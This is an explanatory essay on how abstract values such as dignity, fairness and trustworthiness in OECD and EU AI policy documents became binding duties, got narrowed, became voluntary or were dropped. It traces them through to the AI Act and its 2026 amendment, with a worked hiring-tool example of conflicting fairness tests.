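# How abstract values in AI policy documents are turned into requirements, weakened or dropped

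## The documents, their values and the ways a value can take effect

Since 2019, governments and international bodies have published documents on how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these documents rest on a few broad values: AI should respect human dignity, deserve trust and put people first. Operationalising a value means turning it into something that an authority can require, a developer can do and an inspector can check. Some values that began as statements of principle have become legal prohibitions, while others have got no further than a voluntary code or have been left out of later documents.

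Human dignity has gone from an abstract value to a requirement at least once. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income democracies, included it in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually known as the OECD Principles. Dignity is one of nine items there that the developers and operators of AI should respect. It is listed without explanation, and a developer could not tell from the list which products it rules out. Dignity was still an aspiration in the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in which the Commission wanted European AI "grounded in our values and fundamental rights such as human dignity".

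The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, bans several manipulative and controlling uses of AI, and its preamble gives respect for human dignity as one of the reasons. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to add a ban aimed at "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude or sexual images of real people. Its preamble lists the victims' dignity among the things these apps endanger. Broadly, the new clause in Article 5 of the AI Act forbids anyone to market or use an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts without that person's explicit consent. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, the ban applies from 2 December 2026. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's introduction to the law, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the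 Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (2025), puts the highest fines under the Act at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

An inspector can check whether the person is identifiable, whether the picture looks real and whether the person consented. But the clause doesn't mention dignity, and it leaves out most of what people mean by the word. For example, a ban on fake nudes doesn't help a jobseeker who finds it degrading that software discarded her application.

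### Five documents

More than fifty experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities did the preparatory work for the OECD Principles. The text contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations to governments. It had 47 adherents by May 2024, including the EU, as the OECD (2024) reported when it updated the wording.

The European work ran in parallel. In 2018 the Commission, the EU body that proposes its laws, set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) came out six weeks before the OECD Principles, after more than 500 comments on a draft. The group named seven requirements that a system should meet to count as trustworthy:

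- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep watch over the system
- technical robustness and safety: the system is secure and accurate, with a fallback if something goes wrong
- privacy and data governance: it protects personal data and runs on data of good quality
- transparency: people know that they are dealing with a machine and can get an explanation of its decisions
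- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it avoids unfair bias and is open to users with disabilities
- societal and environmental well-being: it benefits people, later generations included, and is sustainable
- accountability: someone answers for its results, and people can seek redress

It also attached an assessment list, a set of questions with which an organisation can examine its own systems.

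Smuha recalls that the Commission had no new regulation in mind when the group began its work. It changed course because the experts pointed to gaps in the law, civil society organisations demanded mandatory rules, and some companies wanted legal certainty. In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper on AI, a document that sets out options before it proposes legislation. Over 350 organisations had by then tried out the assessment list, and the Commission wrote that their feedback showed that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The AI Act later imposed duties on all three.

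The Commission published its draft of the Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on a compromise in December 2023. Smuha describes the result as essentially product safety legislation. The Act bans some practices outright, and its main requirements apply to high-risk systems. These are either AI in products already covered by safety law, such as toys, cars and medical devices, or AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring people or detecting exam fraud. Transparency requirements apply to chatbots and generators of synthetic media, and a separate chapter covers the large general-purpose models behind many of them. The Act adds no requirements for systems outside these categories.

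The Digital Omnibus on AI changed the Act in 2026. It postponed the main high-risk duties and entered into force six days before they were due to start.

| Document | Issued by | Dates | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Principles | OECD Council | 22 May 2019; revisions on 8 November 2023 and 3 May 2024 | Non-binding recommendation |
| Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | High-Level Expert Group on AI | 8 April 2019 | Non-binding expert advice |
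| White Paper on AI | European Commission | 19 February 2020 | None; policy options for consultation |
| AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | European Union | Proposal April 2021; in force 1 August 2024 | Binding; duties start in stages until August 2028 |
| Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | European Union | 8 July 2026; in force 27 July 2026 | Binding; amends the AI Act |

### Values without definitions

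The OECD Principles open by defining five terms: AI system, AI system lifecycle, AI actors, AI knowledge and stakeholders. They do not define dignity, trustworthiness or human-centredness. The OECD has rewritten its definition of an AI system since 2019 but has still not defined the values. Drafters generally define the systems a text covers much more carefully than the values those systems are supposed to respect.

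The documents usually mention trust together with adoption, and three of them treat it at least partly as a means of getting people to use the technology. In its preamble, the OECD Council hopes for "turning AI trustworthiness into a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". The European Commission wrote in the White Paper, "Trustworthiness is also a prerequisite for its uptake." One aim of the AI Act, given in its first paragraph, is "to promote the uptake of human centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The expert group came closest to a definition, saying that trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. But "ethical" here means that the system respects ethical principles and values, so the reader still has to find out which ones and to what extent.

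"Human-centred" means different things in different documents. The OECD puts human-centred and democratic values at the head of a list that runs from non-discrimination to labour rights. The European Union's AI Act uses "human-centric" to describe the purpose of AI, which "should serve as a tool for people" and have human well-being as its ultimate aim. A company could accept either version without changing its products or services.

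The first article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects dignity, but EU documents on AI do not always name it. The White Paper states that, given AI's major impact on society and "the need to build trust", AI must rest on values "such as human dignity and privacy protection". Four years later, the preamble of the AI Act repeats this sentence with light edits, but replaces dignity and privacy with a reference to Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union. This changes little in law, because Article 2 itself begins with human dignity, but readers now have to look up the treaty to see that.

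### Recitals and articles

That sentence is in a recital, and its position matters more than its wording. In an EU regulation, the recitals are the numbered paragraphs after the word "Whereas", in which the legislators state their reasons. The articles follow, after the formula "HAVE ADOPTED THIS REGULATION", and create the duties, rights and powers.

The verb usually shows whether a provision is binding. Recital 6 of the AI Act reads "AI should be a human-centric technology", and no authority can fine a company for breaching it. Article 4, on AI literacy, reads "Providers and deployers of AI systems shall take measures", and it binds every company or public body that supplies AI systems or uses them in its work. But not every article imposes an obligation. The Digital Omnibus on AI inserted Article 4a, which lets organisations process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin,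 to find and correct bias. For most of the organisations it covers, the European Union added that the permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

Courts and authorities still consult recitals when an article is unclear. For example, the ban on nudification apps depends on whether an image is "realistic", and Article 5 leaves much room for argument about what that means. In recital 12 of the Omnibus, the legislators explain that they mean a credible, real-life depiction of the person's face, voice or body, and that cartoonish or physically impossible bodies fall outside the ban. A value that appears only in a recital may therefore affect how a judge reads a duty, but it cannot create a duty that the articles lack.

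### Soft law, binding law, standards and company policy

The OECD Principles and the expert group's guidelines are soft law, meaning guidelines, recommendations and codes that carry no legal penalty. Their wording is open to interpretation. Under the OECD Principles, developers and operators should put in place safeguards that are "appropriate to the context" and in keeping with current technical practice, and the organisation that must do this will often also judge what the context calls for. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *OECD updates AI principles* (2024), describes the Principles as a non-binding instrument that represents a political commitment by the adhering countries. A government that ignores them therefore still risks embarrassment before its peers.

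Binding law is backed by enforcement. Each EU member state designates authorities to supervise compliance with the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can lodge a complaint, and the fines are large. Binding and voluntary instruments often cover the same subject. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page, for instance, presents the law together with the AI Pact, a voluntary initiative that invites companies to comply with the law's key obligations.

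Soft law can also become hard law, and the clearest case is the definition of an AI system. On 8 November 2023 the OECD adopted a new definition, built around a machine's capacity to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. EU negotiators reached their compromise on the AI Act a month later. According to recital 12 of the Act, its definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations", and the recital goes on to list the same elements in almost the same words. Wording that was not binding when the OECD adopted it now determines which products fall under a European regulation.

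The AI Act sets out what the provider of a high-risk system must achieve, for example that people can oversee the system, but specifies little about how. Standards bodies work out the methods in technical standards. A standard is harmonised if the Commission has requested it and the EU's Official Journal has published its reference. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty, but providers may prove compliance in some other way. Few have had this choice so far, because by October 2026 only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament.

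An organisation's own policy comes last in this order and is closest to practice. Suppose an employer uses AI to rank job applications. The law requires human oversight, and a standard could describe how to design and test it. The employer's policy would say who in the personnel department may overrule the ranking and how much time they have for each file. Management can enforce this policy against staff, but can also rewrite it quickly. Outsiders can rarely hold the organisation to it unless a law or a contract gives them the right.

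### Four outcomes

When a value passes from one of these documents to the next, one of four things can happen to its content.

- It becomes a checkable duty. The OECD Principles ask for transparency; under the AI Act, AI-generated images, audio, video and text must carry a clear mark of their artificial origin.
- It narrows to part of its meaning. The expert group wrote that "unfair bias must be avoided"; in the AI Act's summary of the guidelines, the European Union speaks of unfair biases "that are prohibited by Union or national law", so that bias which is unfair but legal drops out.
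- It becomes voluntary. The guidelines ask for environmentally friendly AI; the duties for high-risk systems that Smuha lists contain nothing of the kind, and recital 27 of the Act passes the principle on to codes of conduct.
- It disappears. The High-Level Expert Group on AI wanted developers to consider "other living beings" as well as humans; the Act's summary of the guidelines does not mention them.

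More than one of these things can happen to the same value. Dignity became a checkable duty in the ban on nudification apps, but its scope narrowed sharply in the process. Some cases are also hard to classify. Since the 2026 amendment, the article on AI literacy still requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer requires them to ensure any particular level of it. This is a narrowing because a duty remains, though a critic could fairly call it a removal.

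Postponement fits none of the four categories. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved the start of the rules for listed high-risk uses, including hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duty of human oversight remains in the Act, but the provider of a CV-sorting tool does not have to comply with it until the later date.

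## How an abstract value is made checkable

A developer cannot tell from the word "privacy" alone which data an app may store. Before an inspector can check the app, someone has to decide what privacy means, what it requires of the app and what evidence will show that the app meets the requirement. In *Design for values*, the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel (2024) calls the first of these steps conceptualisation and the second specification. Conceptualisation clarifies what a value means in general, and specification translates it into norms and design requirements for a particular setting.

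Van de Poel's example is privacy in a health app. Some writers understand privacy as secrecy, and on that view the developers should collect as little personal data as they can, store it anonymously if possible and delete it after a time. Others understand it as control over one's own data, which EU data protection law expresses as informed consent. The app then needs a screen where users choose what to share with whom, and a database that records their choices. A third view, contextual integrity, is that data should go only where the norms of the situation allow. For example, most people think it is right for their doctor to see their medical data but wrong for their employer to see it. The developers would have to settle such norms beforehand and build them into the app. An app that lets patients forward their records to an employer gives them control but may well break the contextual norm.

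### From value to indicator

Van de Poel arranges the results in a values hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is what it takes to respect the value in a given setting, and a design requirement is what to build. People can work down the hierarchy from a value, or start from an existing requirement and ask what it is for. Anyone checking the product needs a fourth level, the indicator, which is what they measure or look at as evidence. The table shows one reading of fairness at all four levels, for software that selects job applicants.

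| Level | What someone decides | Example | Who typically decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | What matters | Fairness | Legislators, expert groups, company boards |
| Norm | What respecting the value means in this setting | Qualified applicants have the same chance, whatever group they belong to | Regulators, standards bodies, the employer |
| Requirement | What someone must do about it | The vendor keeps the selection rates of qualified women and qualified men within five percentage points of each other | Standards bodies, the vendor, the buyer who writes the contract |
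| Indicator | What to measure as evidence | The shares of qualified women and qualified men selected in the past year | Testers, auditors |

Each step adds something that the level above does not contain. The word "fairness" does not imply a margin of five points, and someone who prefers two points or ten is not making a logical mistake. *From Principles to Practice* (2020) illustrates this with a lake. It was published by the AI Ethics Impact Group, led by the German electrical engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. In the example, everyone around the lake wants good water, but the people who drink from it want a low phosphate level, while those who fish in it want a higher one because the fish need phosphate for their food chain. Both sides can measure phosphate precisely, but they cannot settle which level is good by measuring it better. The group therefore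 regards choosing an indicator as no less a value judgement than choosing the value itself.

Many of these judgements are made by people who don't think of themselves as policymakers. Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025), in *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, describe an imaginary project to build a hiring platform. Data scientists deal with fairness and bias while they train the language model, the personnel department defines how the platform ranks people, and a legal expert validates the documents. One of the sample requirements is easy to check: "Each model decision must be accompanied by a plain-language explanation." Another is that the system must comply with the AI Act, so the reader has to consult the law to find out what to check. None of the samples covers fairness, although it is the first concern on the project's list.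 The samples are only illustrations, but the researchers call the translation of such concerns into written requirements underexplored.

Van de Poel thinks the people a technology affects should deliberate about the values involved, rather than leaving designers or their clients to settle them alone. He notes that these people may disagree about whether a value is relevant, how much weight it has, what it means in general, or what it requires in a particular case. They can sometimes agree on a requirement without agreeing on the value behind it. A known weakness of negotiation is that the result may suit the most powerful parties and neglect marginalised groups or future generations.

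Inviting every interest group is also labour-intensive, according to the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, an account of a session with van de Poel. The account suggests that a smaller group could turn the value into requirements if it records its choices properly. One participant proposed a living document online, so that outsiders could see how the group got from a value to a requirement and add to the document.

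### The expert group's questions

The High-Level Expert Group on AI built its guidelines as a chain of this kind, starting with four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means roughly that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision. The group derived the seven requirements from these principles, and the questions of its assessment list from the requirements. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) records that the group revised the list after the pilot and presented the final version in July 2020.

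Despite their name, the seven requirements are still abstract. A company cannot tell from the word "transparency" what it should do, and only the questions make the requirements concrete. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reproduces some of the 2019 pilot's questions on fairness. The expert group asked whether the organisation had an adequate working definition of fairness and metrics to test it. It also asked, "Did you consider other definitions before choosing this one?" The 2020 version adds a question on whether the organisation consulted the affected communities, such as representatives of older people or people with disabilities.

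A company could answer the question about other definitions with a dated memo that lists the definitions it compared and explains its choice. For the question about metrics, it could produce test results broken down by group. But it does not have to show either document to anyone. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*, the online tool uses the organisation's own answers to draw a chart of how well a system meets the seven requirements. A company that ticks "yes" throughout without any paperwork would get the same chart as one with a full file. The experts say they do not guarantee that a system assessed in this way complies with the requirements, and that the results are meant to help an organisation find areas for improvement. According to the OECD's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in its catalogue of tools, organisations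 may also select the elements that seem relevant to them. A buyer or a regulator therefore learns little from a good result, though ALTAI can help a conscientious team notice what it has overlooked.

### Graded answers

The AI Ethics Impact Group's model has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A criterion defines when a system fulfils or violates a value, and an indicator is a question that helps to monitor the criterion. The observables are answers to that question, graded in an attempt to make them comparable.

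Under the value of transparency, for example, one criterion is that the organisation discloses where its data sets come from. The indicator is the question "Is the data's origin documented?" For the best grade, the organisation must log all training and operating data and keep track of every version of its data sets. The middle grade is for logging by an intermediary such as the data supplier, and the lowest is for no logging. An auditor can ask to see the logs. The group wanted to turn the grades into a label modelled on the energy efficiency label, with a separate rating for each of six values. It left regulators and users to decide which rating is good enough for which purpose.

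Two years later, a revision for the VDE, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), allowed up to seven grades, from A to G, and described the evidence for each in more detail. One indicator is whether the developers have committed themselves to a definition of fairness. Developers get some credit just for providing one. For an A, they must draw it up with the target group and marginalised groups, apply and validate it throughout the system's life, and publish it with their reasons. An auditor would look for the published text and records of the meetings. The grade does not depend on which definition the developers choose.

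The experts who helped draft this scale came from companies such as Bosch, BASF, Siemens and SAP, the testing company TÜV Süd, several universities and research bodies, and the think tank iRights.Lab. The list includes no trade union or consumer association, and the VDE's procedure does not require all potential stakeholders to participate. This is somewhat inconsistent with the scheme's own criteria, which reserve the top grade for developers who involve marginalised groups.

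Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025), in *Implementing AI ethics*, add a level of principles between values and criteria because they consider values too vague to guide action. They count transparency as a principle, whereas the AI Ethics Impact Group counts it as a value and the EU's expert group as a requirement, so the names of the levels are evidently a matter of convention. Martin and her colleagues applied their scheme to a robot that searches for radiological hazards and to a program that swaps faces, and they argue that developers must adapt any scheme of this kind to each use. This makes sense for the people building the robot, but it is a problem for a common label, because a buyer can't easily compare two grades that rest on different questions.

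### One hiring tool and two tests of fairness

The choice of definition can decide whether a system passes. Suppose an employer's hiring tool considers 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and everyone it selects is qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Selected applicants, all qualified | 30 | 20 |
| Selection rate among all applicants | 30% | 20% |
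| Selection rate among qualified applicants | 50% | 50% |

US authorities use the four-fifths rule as a rough check for possible discrimination in hiring. It compares two groups' selection rates among all applicants, and the lower rate should be at least 80 percent of the higher one. Here the ratio is 20 to 30, or 0.67, so the tool fails. Another test, equality of opportunity, covers only qualified applicants. They have a 50 percent chance of being selected in both groups, so the tool passes.

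To try to satisfy both tests, the employer could move three of the 50 places from group A to group B, selecting 27 people from A and 23 from B. The ratio rises to 0.85, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But a qualified applicant now has a 45 percent chance of selection in group A and a 57.5 percent chance in group B, so the tool no longer passes the other test.

Suppose that, in both groups, the tool selects a qualified applicant with probability *t* and an unqualified one with probability *f*. The overall selection rate is then 0.6*t* + 0.4*f* in group A and 0.4*t* + 0.6*f* in group B. These are equal only if *t* = *f*, which means that being qualified makes no difference to an applicant's chance of selection. The four-fifths rule allows some difference between the groups, but *f* must still be at least two sevenths of *t*. If the tool still selected half of the qualified applicants,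 it would have to select at least one in seven of the unqualified.

The AI Ethics Impact Group overlooked this difficulty in 2020. Its best grade for analysing bias in training data requires developers to ensure demographic parity, equality of odds and equality of opportunity together. Demographic parity means that each group has the same overall selection rate, and equality of odds means that *t* and *f* are the same for each group. If the groups differ in their share of qualified people, as they do here, only a tool that ignores qualifications could meet all three. Hauschke and Hildebrandt instead list several common metrics and let developers choose those that fit their own definition.

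The word "fairness" does not specify which test to use, and each test can be defended. The employer can argue that it gave every qualified person the same chance. An applicant from group B can reply that fewer people in her group qualified because they had worse schools, and that a tool which passes this disadvantage on is unfair. Official guidance tends to leave the decision to the organisation. The Australian Government's *Fairness*, for instance, advises that the metrics will depend on the definition adopted, and that users should recognise the trade-offs between criteria. A statistician can calculate the effects of each definition, but someone has to choose one before a tool can be checked against it.

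### Whether an indicator measures the value

An organisation that has chosen a definition may still measure the wrong thing, because nobody can observe fairness or trustworthiness directly. Social scientists use the term "construct validity" for how well an indicator captures what it is meant to measure. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) credits Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach with bringing measurement theory to AI in 2021.

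In the hiring example, the weak point is the word "qualified". The employer cannot see who is qualified and has to infer it, perhaps from the ratings that managers gave to similar people in the past. Suppose that 60 applicants in group B are qualified, as in group A, but the managers' prejudice hides 20 of them. Then the tool selected 20 of the 60, so a qualified applicant from group B had a 33 percent chance of being selected, not 50. The employer's report would still show equal figures for the two groups, so the indicator is invalid even though the arithmetic is right.

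An indicator can also measure a different value from the one it is listed under. Hauschke and Hildebrandt placed their environmental criterion under fairness, so an organisation can improve its fairness rating by running its data centres on renewable electricity. One could defend this as fairness to later generations, but a rejected job applicant who looked up the hiring tool's fairness rating would be unlikely to guess that it depended partly on the source of the tool's electricity.

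Many studies measure trust with questionnaires, or by counting how often people go along with a system's answer. Mehrotra and colleagues object that these methods measure what users believe about a system rather than whether it deserves their trust. A persuasive but unreliable system could score well on both. Mehrotra and colleagues also doubt that companies will voluntarily disclose signs that their products deserve little trust, since doing so would reduce sales.

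A review of two leading AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, screened 235 papers published since 2018 that mention trustworthiness and analysed 43 of them in detail. Following earlier work by van de Poel, it distinguished the values a system is meant to serve, those built into its design and those it realises in use. Transparency was an intended value in 26 papers, fairness in 19 and accountability in 12. The review reports a significant gap between the intended values and those the systems embodied or achieved. For example, developers may add explanations to help people judge a system better, but the explanations can also give people unjustified confidence in it.

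This finding is the reviewers' qualitative judgement about research papers, and they do not count the systems that fell short. A simpler and firmer result is that they found no explicit attempt at verification (checking that a system has the specified properties) or validation (confirming this in real use) in 34 of the 43 papers. Readers of most of these papers therefore cannot tell whether the intended value was realised.

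### The objection to checklists

Herzog and Blank (2024), in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, object to the demand for clearly actionable ethical rules when its purpose is to speed up adoption or create trust. They also object to guidance bought from ethics "experts", because they think both tend to turn ethics into one more kind of technical implementation. They want developers to reflect on principles with others, including people with special insight into the subject, and they call for shared platforms to support this.

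The hiring tool shows how they could be right. An engineer whose task is to get a ratio above 0.8 can finish it by moving three places, and has no reason to ask why fewer people in group B counted as qualified, or whether the employer should use the tool at all. Mehrotra and colleagues also worry that treating regulation as a checklist creates a false sense of security, but add that a compliance deadline often brings a team the budget and attention that it would not otherwise get.

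One argument for specifying a value is that nobody can audit it otherwise. If a vendor promises only that its tool is fair, no test result could prove the vendor wrong. The AI Ethics Impact Group argues that oversight bodies and watchdog organisations cannot measure whether anyone has put a principle into practice while it remains vague. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, likewise recommends standardised, auditable reports on trustworthiness, so that authorities can compare systems with each other and with later versions of the same system.

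This is a good argument for having indicators, but it does not resolve the worry about who picks them. The AI Ethics Impact Group warns that rules about process alone invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments, and move sensitive decisions into internal committees. Herzog and Blank do want principles to reach practice. Much depends on what the organisation has to disclose. If the employer publishes only a ratio of 0.85, a rejected applicant can check the arithmetic, but if it also has to explain why it compared all applicants and not just the qualified ones, she can dispute that choice.

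## What became of the seven ethical requirements in the AI Act

The AI Act made most of the expert group's seven requirements binding, but mainly for high-risk systems. Providers of these systems have detailed duties to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. The Act left environmental and social well-being almost entirely to voluntary codes. For software outside the high-risk category, such as a program that recommends films, hardly any of the seven requirements is binding. The Commission had already done much of this narrowing by February 2020, more than a year before it proposed the Act, when it drew up a shorter list of requirements for high-risk systems only.

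### The dispute over red lines

The guidelines of April 2019 were themselves a compromise. Two members of the expert group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, an algorithm developer at the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never accept. *No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, reports that they held several workshops and proposed ruling out, among other things, research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition and AI systems that operate in disguise. By Metzinger's account, the industry representatives then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the entire document. Metzinger (2019) wrote, "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more," in slides dated 19 March 2019, three weeks before the guidelines were published.

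Klöver and Fanta counted 26 of the 52 experts as coming from companies or their lobbying associations, and four as specialists in ethics. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, a group member, told them that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads DIGITALEUROPE, an association of large technology companies and national trade bodies, declined to comment to the journalists. Her public statement, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), calls the result a breakthrough for a very diverse group and does not mention red lines.

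In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with him on passages that did not make it into the final text, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019).

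Smuha (2019) gave the fullest defence of the guidelines in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She had coordinated the expert group at the Commission, but wrote in her own name. In her view, no stakeholders could impose their opinion on the others because the group adopted the guidelines by consensus. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but none did. She also pointed to a passage on trade-offs, where the experts wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that development and use of a system "should not proceed in that form" if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

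That passage means Metzinger went too far when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. But the passage names no practices, and it leaves developers to decide whether their own products are unacceptable. The signatures also don't show who wanted the red lines removed. Under a consensus rule, no faction can impose its text, but any determined faction has a good chance of blocking one. Industry was not alone in using this leverage. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave if a section on the long-term risks of very intelligent systems stayed in. The group cut the section down to a footnote.

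The digital rights organisation Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvégi was one of the 52 experts, urged the Commission to recognise the need for red lines. The AI Act eventually banned social scoring and restricted the police's use of live facial recognition. It does not apply to military AI.

### The White Paper's shorter list

In June 2019 the same experts advised the EU to consider binding rules on traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI that can significantly affect people's lives. Smuha cites this advice against the charge that the guidelines were a way of avoiding regulation. The Commission took up much of it in the White Paper eight months later. There the European Commission named all seven requirements, and several pages further on set out what a law might actually demand:

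- training data that is broad enough for safety and representative enough to avoid prohibited discrimination
- records of the data and of the methods used to build and test the system
- information about what the system can do, how accurate it is and whether people are dealing with a machine
- robustness and accuracy, including results that others can reproduce and resistance to attacks
- human oversight
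- special rules for certain uses, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces

In its White Paper, the European Commission kept human oversight and robustness under their own names and divided transparency between record-keeping and providing information. Fairness became mostly a matter of training data and covered only discrimination that was already illegal. The Commission left much of privacy to existing data protection law and kept little of accountability beyond record-keeping. It omitted societal and environmental well-being from its list of requirements. Elsewhere in the paper, it wrote that the environmental impact of AI "needs to be duly considered" over a system's whole life and supply chain, but it proposed no requirement to do so.

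The narrower scope was at least as important. The expert group had addressed its guidelines to everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI professionally, whatever the system. The Commission now wanted to regulate an application only if both its sector and its use carried significant risks. Healthcare, for instance, would probably qualify as a high-risk sector, but a flaw in a hospital's appointment scheduling would not normally be serious enough to justify legislation. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification would always count as high-risk. Existing EU law would continue to apply to all other AI, and the Commission argued that a wider regime could place a disproportionate burden on companies, especially small ones.

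This is a reasonable argument against making the provider of a spam filter keep a ten-year technical file. It is a less convincing reason to leave out a value altogether, because a high-risk system can also waste energy. Two months later, two of the expert group's ethicists, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, published a review in Tagesspiegel Background. *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* reports that many members of the group were disappointed. Peschl, summarising the article, writes that the two ethicists welcomed the emphasis on trustworthiness but found the ethical dimension almost absent.

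### The proposal and Parliament's general principles

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 turned the White Paper's list into articles. Grozdanovski's *The ontological congruency in the EU's data protection and data processing legislation* compares the proposal with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Both laws rest on similar principles, but the GDPR gives people rights that they can use themselves. Under the GDPR, transparency becomes a person's right to see the data that an organisation holds on them, whereas the proposed AI Act required the provider to supply information to the organisation using the system. The proposal gave a rejected job applicant, for example, no right that she could invoke herself. It also included an article on voluntary codes of conduct, which suggested environmental sustainability as one of their subjects.

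The European Parliament tried to bring the values back for every AI system. On 14 June 2023 it voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for amendments that included a new Article 4a with general principles for all AI. According to the EU's official summary of the vote, all operators covered by the law "should make every effort" to follow six principles. These have the same names as the first six of the expert group's requirements, but accountability, the seventh, is not included.

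Article 4a was weaker than its title suggests. Under its second paragraph, providers of high-risk systems would have complied with the principles by meeting the detailed requirements elsewhere in the Act. The principles would not have created new obligations for other systems, so an authority could hardly have fined the maker of a film recommender for neglecting social well-being. But a court could have relied on the principles more firmly because they would have been in an article, and Parliament also wanted the Commission to include them in its requests for technical standards.

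Article 4a did not survive the negotiations with the member states. Parliament's position of 13 March 2024 replaced the earlier amendments, as a footnote in the European Union's text of that position records, and the principles moved to recital 27. (The Act has had an Article 4a again since 2026, but this is the unrelated permission to process sensitive data in order to correct bias.)

*Recital 27*, the full text of the recital on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site, explains six of the principles in nearly the same words as Parliament's Article 4a. Accountability is back on the list but has no explanation, probably because Parliament's text had none to copy. The expert group had called the seven items requirements, but in the recital they are "seven non-binding ethical principles", which people should translate into the design and use of AI models "when possible".

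Under recital 7 of the AI Act, the common rules for high-risk systems should also take the guidelines into account. This gives lawyers some basis for using the guidelines to interpret the duties for high-risk systems, but none for claiming that low-risk systems must follow them.

### The seven requirements in the final Act

The table shows where each requirement ended up in the Act as adopted in 2024. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts its own name on it, while a deployer uses it professionally. Most of the high-risk duties have yet to start. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, those for AI in regulated products apply only from August 2028.

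| Requirement in the guidelines | Main articles | Who must comply | Systems covered | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14, 26, 27 | Providers; deployers; for Article 27, only some deployers | High-risk | A general duty to help users make their own informed choices |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Providers | High-risk | Reproducible results as a separate requirement |
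| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Providers | High-risk | Most of privacy, which remains in data protection law |
| Transparency | 11, 12, 13, 26, 50, 86 | Providers and deployers | High-risk; under Article 50, also chatbots, synthetic media and some biometric systems | A right to an explanation of decisions by other systems |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, 16 | Providers | High-risk | Bias that is unfair but legal; diverse teams and stakeholder participation |
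| Societal and environmental well-being | 53 (energy use only); 95 (voluntary) | Providers of general-purpose models, for energy use | General-purpose models; under Article 95, any system | Nearly everything |
| Accountability | 17, 26, 27 | Providers; deployers; for Article 27, only some deployers | High-risk | A duty to document ethical trade-offs; compensation, which other laws cover |

Robustness, documentation and data governance gained the most detail. For example, a vendor selling a tool that ranks job applications must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights under Article 9, and repeat this throughout the tool's life. Article 10 requires the vendor to know where its training data came from and check it for possible bias and gaps. Before the sale, the vendor must prepare a technical file under Article 11 covering the design, data and tests, and keep it for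 ten years. The tool must record events automatically under Article 12, and the employer must keep the logs for at least six months. Article 15 requires the vendor to declare how accurate the tool is and protect it against attacks such as manipulated training data. Article 17 requires a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff.

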